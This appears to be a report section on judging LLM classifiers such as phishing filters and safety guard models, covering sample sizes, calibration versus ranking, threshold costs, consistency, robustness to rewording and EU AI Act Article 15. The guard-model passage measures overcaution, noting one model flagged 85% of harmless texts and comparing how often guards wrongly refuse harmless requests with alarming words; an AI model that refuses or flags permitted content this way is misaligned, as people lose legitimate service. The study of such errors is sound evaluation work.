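In the phishing study, LLaMA-3-8B had an accuracy of 95.5% and GPT-4 had 96.6%. Miller gives a formula for the number of texts needed to detect such a difference. With one run per model, an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level, it becomes:

texts needed = 7.85 × (share of texts that exactly one model gets right − difference²) / difference²

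The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection. The difference is 0.011. The answer depends on how many mistakes the two models share:

| Texts both models get wrong | Texts exactly one gets right | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (unrelated mistakes) | 7.6% | About 4,900 |
| 2.5% | 2.9% | About 1,900 |
| 3.4% (LLaMA repeats all of GPT-4's mistakes) | 1.1% | About 700 |

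The first row is probably too pessimistic, since Kim and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes. A few thousand test emails should therefore be enough to separate these two accuracies, but a few hundred would not be.

The two models are much harder to tell apart on calibration, because their ECEs differed by only 0.004 (0.030 and 0.034). If both models were overconfident at every level, ECE would equal mean confidence minus accuracy, and the difference in ECE would be about as noisy as the difference in accuracy. Detecting the difference in ECE would then take roughly 14,000 texts if 2.5% of them were texts that both models got wrong, and 37,000 if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

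## Which property matters for which use?

Calibration matters most when a company sends cases below a fixed level of confidence to a person, or weighs the harm of a mistake against the effort of checking. Consistency matters when people with the same case should get the same decision, or when researchers need to reproduce results. Robustness matters when wording varies, and most of all when the writer is trying to fool the classifier.

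A company that can choose its threshold by testing on labelled cases mainly needs a classifier that ranks cases correctly by risk, so it can sometimes manage without calibration.

### The cost of overconfidence

Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails, of which 104 are phishing. Delivering a phishing email costs €100 on average. Having a person check an email costs €2, and the person always decides correctly. Checking an email is therefore worth the money when the probability that it is phishing is above 2/100, or 2%.

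The company can choose between two filters that sort the emails into the same three groups but give them different probabilities:

| Emails | Really phishing | Calibrated filter | Overconfident filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 98.8% |

Both filters label the last group as phishing and the rest as safe, so both are right on 976 emails, an accuracy of 97.6%. The company sends every email with a probability above 2% to a person and delivers the others:

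| Filter | Emails checked | Cost of checking | Phishing delivered | Cost of attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 200 | €400 | 4 | €400 | €800 |
| Overconfident | 100 | €200 | 14 | €1,400 | €1,600 |

The overconfident filter costs twice as much, although its ECE is only 0.022, lower than that of any model in Ganiuly and Smaiyl's phishing study. The extra cost comes from the middle group, where the true probability is above the threshold but the filter's estimate is below it. If a missed attack cost only €10, the threshold would be 20%, and both filters would cost €340.

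### Tuning the threshold instead

The company can also fix this by lowering the overconfident filter's threshold to 1%, without correcting its probabilities. The filter then sends a person the same 200 emails as the calibrated filter and costs the same €800.

In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) give a general argument against treating calibration as a requirement for trust. They start from an ideal classifier that gives every case its true probability. For many decisions, the best rule is to act on every case above some threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. Any other classifier that ranks the cases in the same order can select the same cases with its own threshold, so it can achieve the best possible result even if all its probabilities are wrong.

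Calibration doesn't guarantee that a filter helps the company choose which emails to check. A filter that gave all 1,000 emails a probability of 10.4% would be perfectly calibrated, but the company could only check them all, at a cost of €2,000, or deliver them all, at a cost of €10,400.

Vashistha and Farahi recommend choosing models by AUC, which here measures how well the scores separate phishing from safe emails. They compared three kinds of classifier, none of them language models, at predicting which households owned their home. Logistic regression had the best accuracy before tuning (73.6%) and the best Brier score, while a random forest had the best AUC. With the best threshold for each, the random forest was right 74.4% of the time and logistic regression 73.9%. This fits the theory, but the 0.5-point difference is barely larger than the 0.4-point uncertainty in each figure.

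The proof covers only two-label tasks and classifiers that put examples in exactly the right order. When two classifiers both make ordering mistakes, the one with the higher AUC can be worse at the threshold a company needs, because AUC averages over all thresholds.

### When the probabilities have to be right

Tuning requires labelled cases like the ones the classifier will meet. Without them, a company has to calculate its threshold from the costs and take the probabilities at face value. Subramani and colleagues build their ACUTE protocol, a method for estimating how far to trust a model's answers, around this situation. They derive the lowest confidence at which a user should accept an answer:

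threshold = (gain from rejecting a wrong answer) / (gain from accepting a right answer + gain from rejecting a wrong answer)

In the email example, accepting a correct "safe" label saves a €2 check, and rejecting a wrong one saves €98 (the €100 attack minus the check). The threshold is 98/100, so the company should deliver an email unchecked only if the filter is at least 98% confident that it is safe. Equivalently, it should check every email with a phishing probability above 2%.

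Their results on multiple-choice exam questions show how much miscalibration can cost under such a rule. They scored several sources of confidence by EURO, the share of the best possible gain that a user would get. These are averages over six models:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | EURO, thresholds below 1/3 | EURO, thresholds above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
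| Token probabilities after correction | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The correction in the second row uses only the model's original confidence, so the rise from 0.54 to 0.74 comes from making that confidence more accurate. The third row has the same calibration error but a higher EURO, which supports Vashistha and Farahi's point that calibration isn't enough. Subramani and colleagues agree, and the two groups disagree only about whether a user can rely on having a well-tuned threshold.

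Some uses need more than calibration on average, because errors in different groups can cancel out. For example, a security officer who uses an email filter's probabilities to judge the risk from invoices needs local calibration, so that the probabilities are right for invoices and not just for all emails together. Vashistha and Farahi's 2024 paper excludes tasks that need an unbiased estimate of risk. Their 2025 paper, *I-Trustworthy Models*, proposes local calibration as the standard for trusting a classifier's probabilities themselves.

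The two positions therefore apply to different situations:

| Situation | What the classifier needs |
|---|---|
| A team checks the riskiest 100 emails each day | Correct order |
| A company tunes one threshold on recent labelled emails | Correct order |
| A company calculates the threshold from costs | Correct order and calibration |
| Costs differ from case to case | Correct order and calibration |
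| A person reads the probability as the risk of this kind of case | Local calibration |

A company whose costs vary could in theory tune a threshold for each cost. To do so, it would have to learn which true probability each score corresponds to, which amounts to calibrating the classifier.

A classifier can also lose its calibration when harmful cases become rarer. Suppose a filter is calibrated on a test in which half the emails are phishing, and a company then uses it where only 5% are. If the phishing and legitimate emails are otherwise like those in the test, only 5% of the emails given a 50% probability of phishing will actually be phishing. The filter still ranks emails in the same order, but the company has to recalibrate the probabilities or tune the threshold again.

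### Identical cases and repeated attempts

Pairwise agreement directly shows how often a classifier treats identical cases differently. If a moderation system has a pairwise agreement of 92%, two people who post the same comment will get different decisions 8% of the time. That is hard to defend in an appeal, even if the system's accuracy is high. Researchers who use an LLM to label documents have a similar problem when another team repeats their work and gets different labels.

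Inconsistency can also help attackers. Suppose someone sends a phishing email to 20 employees, and two filters each catch 90% of phishing copies. The consistent filter gives every copy of an email the same label, so it has a 10% chance of letting the email through to everyone. The inconsistent filter decides separately for each copy, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a single employee's mistake is enough for the attack to succeed, the inconsistent filter is much more dangerous. Reusing the first label would solve this for identical copies, but not for copies with small differences.

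### Ordinary and hostile rewording

A company that routes customer messages needs to know how much accuracy its classifier loses to ordinary typos and different ways of writing. Average accuracy over realistic rewordings is a suitable measure, because customers aren't trying to confuse the system. A phishing filter also needs a worst-case test with a stated number of attempts, because attackers change their messages to get past it.

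Neither calibration nor tuning on ordinary emails protects a filter against attackers who reword their emails. Suppose they reword 20 of the 90 phishing emails in the riskiest group, and the calibrated filter now puts those 20 in the safest group. It delivers 24 phishing emails instead of four, and the total cost rises from €800 to €2,760, which is more than the €2,000 it would cost to check every email. Phishing now makes up 2.9% of the safest group, but the filter still estimates 0.5%.

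### Evidence from content moderation

Guard models are LLM classifiers that label the requests people send to a chatbot, and often its replies, as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The models' average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. Several models gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%.

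The guards also did badly on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The best one, WildGuard, had an F1 of 92.8% on these but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence can't explain most of that error, because an F1 of 92.8% requires an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so overconfidence can add at most 13.4 points to ECE. Unless one of the figures is wrong, WildGuard was mostly underconfident on these requests, and a fixed confidence threshold would send many correctly labelled cases to a person.

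Some guard models also reacted to the request when they should have been classifying the reply. A blank reply is harmless whatever the request, but Llama-Guard3 gave blank replies an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe requests and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

Temperature scaling helped little when Liu and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on replies, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted the temperature for general-purpose LLMs on half of a pooled set of texts and tested it on the other half, and ECE fell to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a company should fit the temperature on its own texts.

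Hu compared six general-purpose LLMs and four guards on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. He also measured how many errors remained after the least confident half of the answers went to a person:

| Model | ECE | Errors, all answers | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |

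OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same ECE, but human review reduced the error rate by about a quarter for OLMo and by two-thirds for Qwen. This is direct evidence from text classification that ECE is a poor guide to how much human review will help. The models' stated confidence scores were better calibrated than their token probabilities, but worse at picking out mistakes. Temperature scaling can correct the calibration of token probabilities without changing how they rank predictions, so they are probably the better choice when the provider shares them.

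Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu calculates a moderator's cost from both error rates, the share of harmful content and the relative cost of a miss. If 5% of content is harmful and each mistake costs one unit, his error rates give an average cost per text of 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cost is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen. A company therefore needs to know how much each kind of mistake costs it and how common harmful content is before it can choose between the two models.

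These error patterns partly depended on the prompt. Hu tested two prompt changes on four models and three datasets. Rewording the policy left the direction of a model's errors unchanged in 11 of 12 cases. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction in 4 of the 12, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo.

The guards had lower average false-alarm rates and ECE than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

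Newer guard models can be similar in accuracy but differ noticeably in calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which hides some of a text's words and compares how well it can predict them assuming the text is safe with how well it can predict them assuming the text is unsafe. Its average F1 was 84.9%, compared with 82.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model. Its ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard also accepted 87.9% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard, whose F1 was 84.8%, accepted 77.0%. The researchers were testing their own model, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

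### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Consistency here means that the system maintains its performance over time, which is different from giving the same text the same label twice. The article doesn't mention calibration.

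According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system should also withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and its provider should take measures against inputs designed to mislead it. A provider could therefore declare high accuracy without publishing anything about how far users can trust the system's confidence.

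The requirements depend on what a classifier is for. One that screens job applications would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary mail filter would not. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the date as 2 August 2028.
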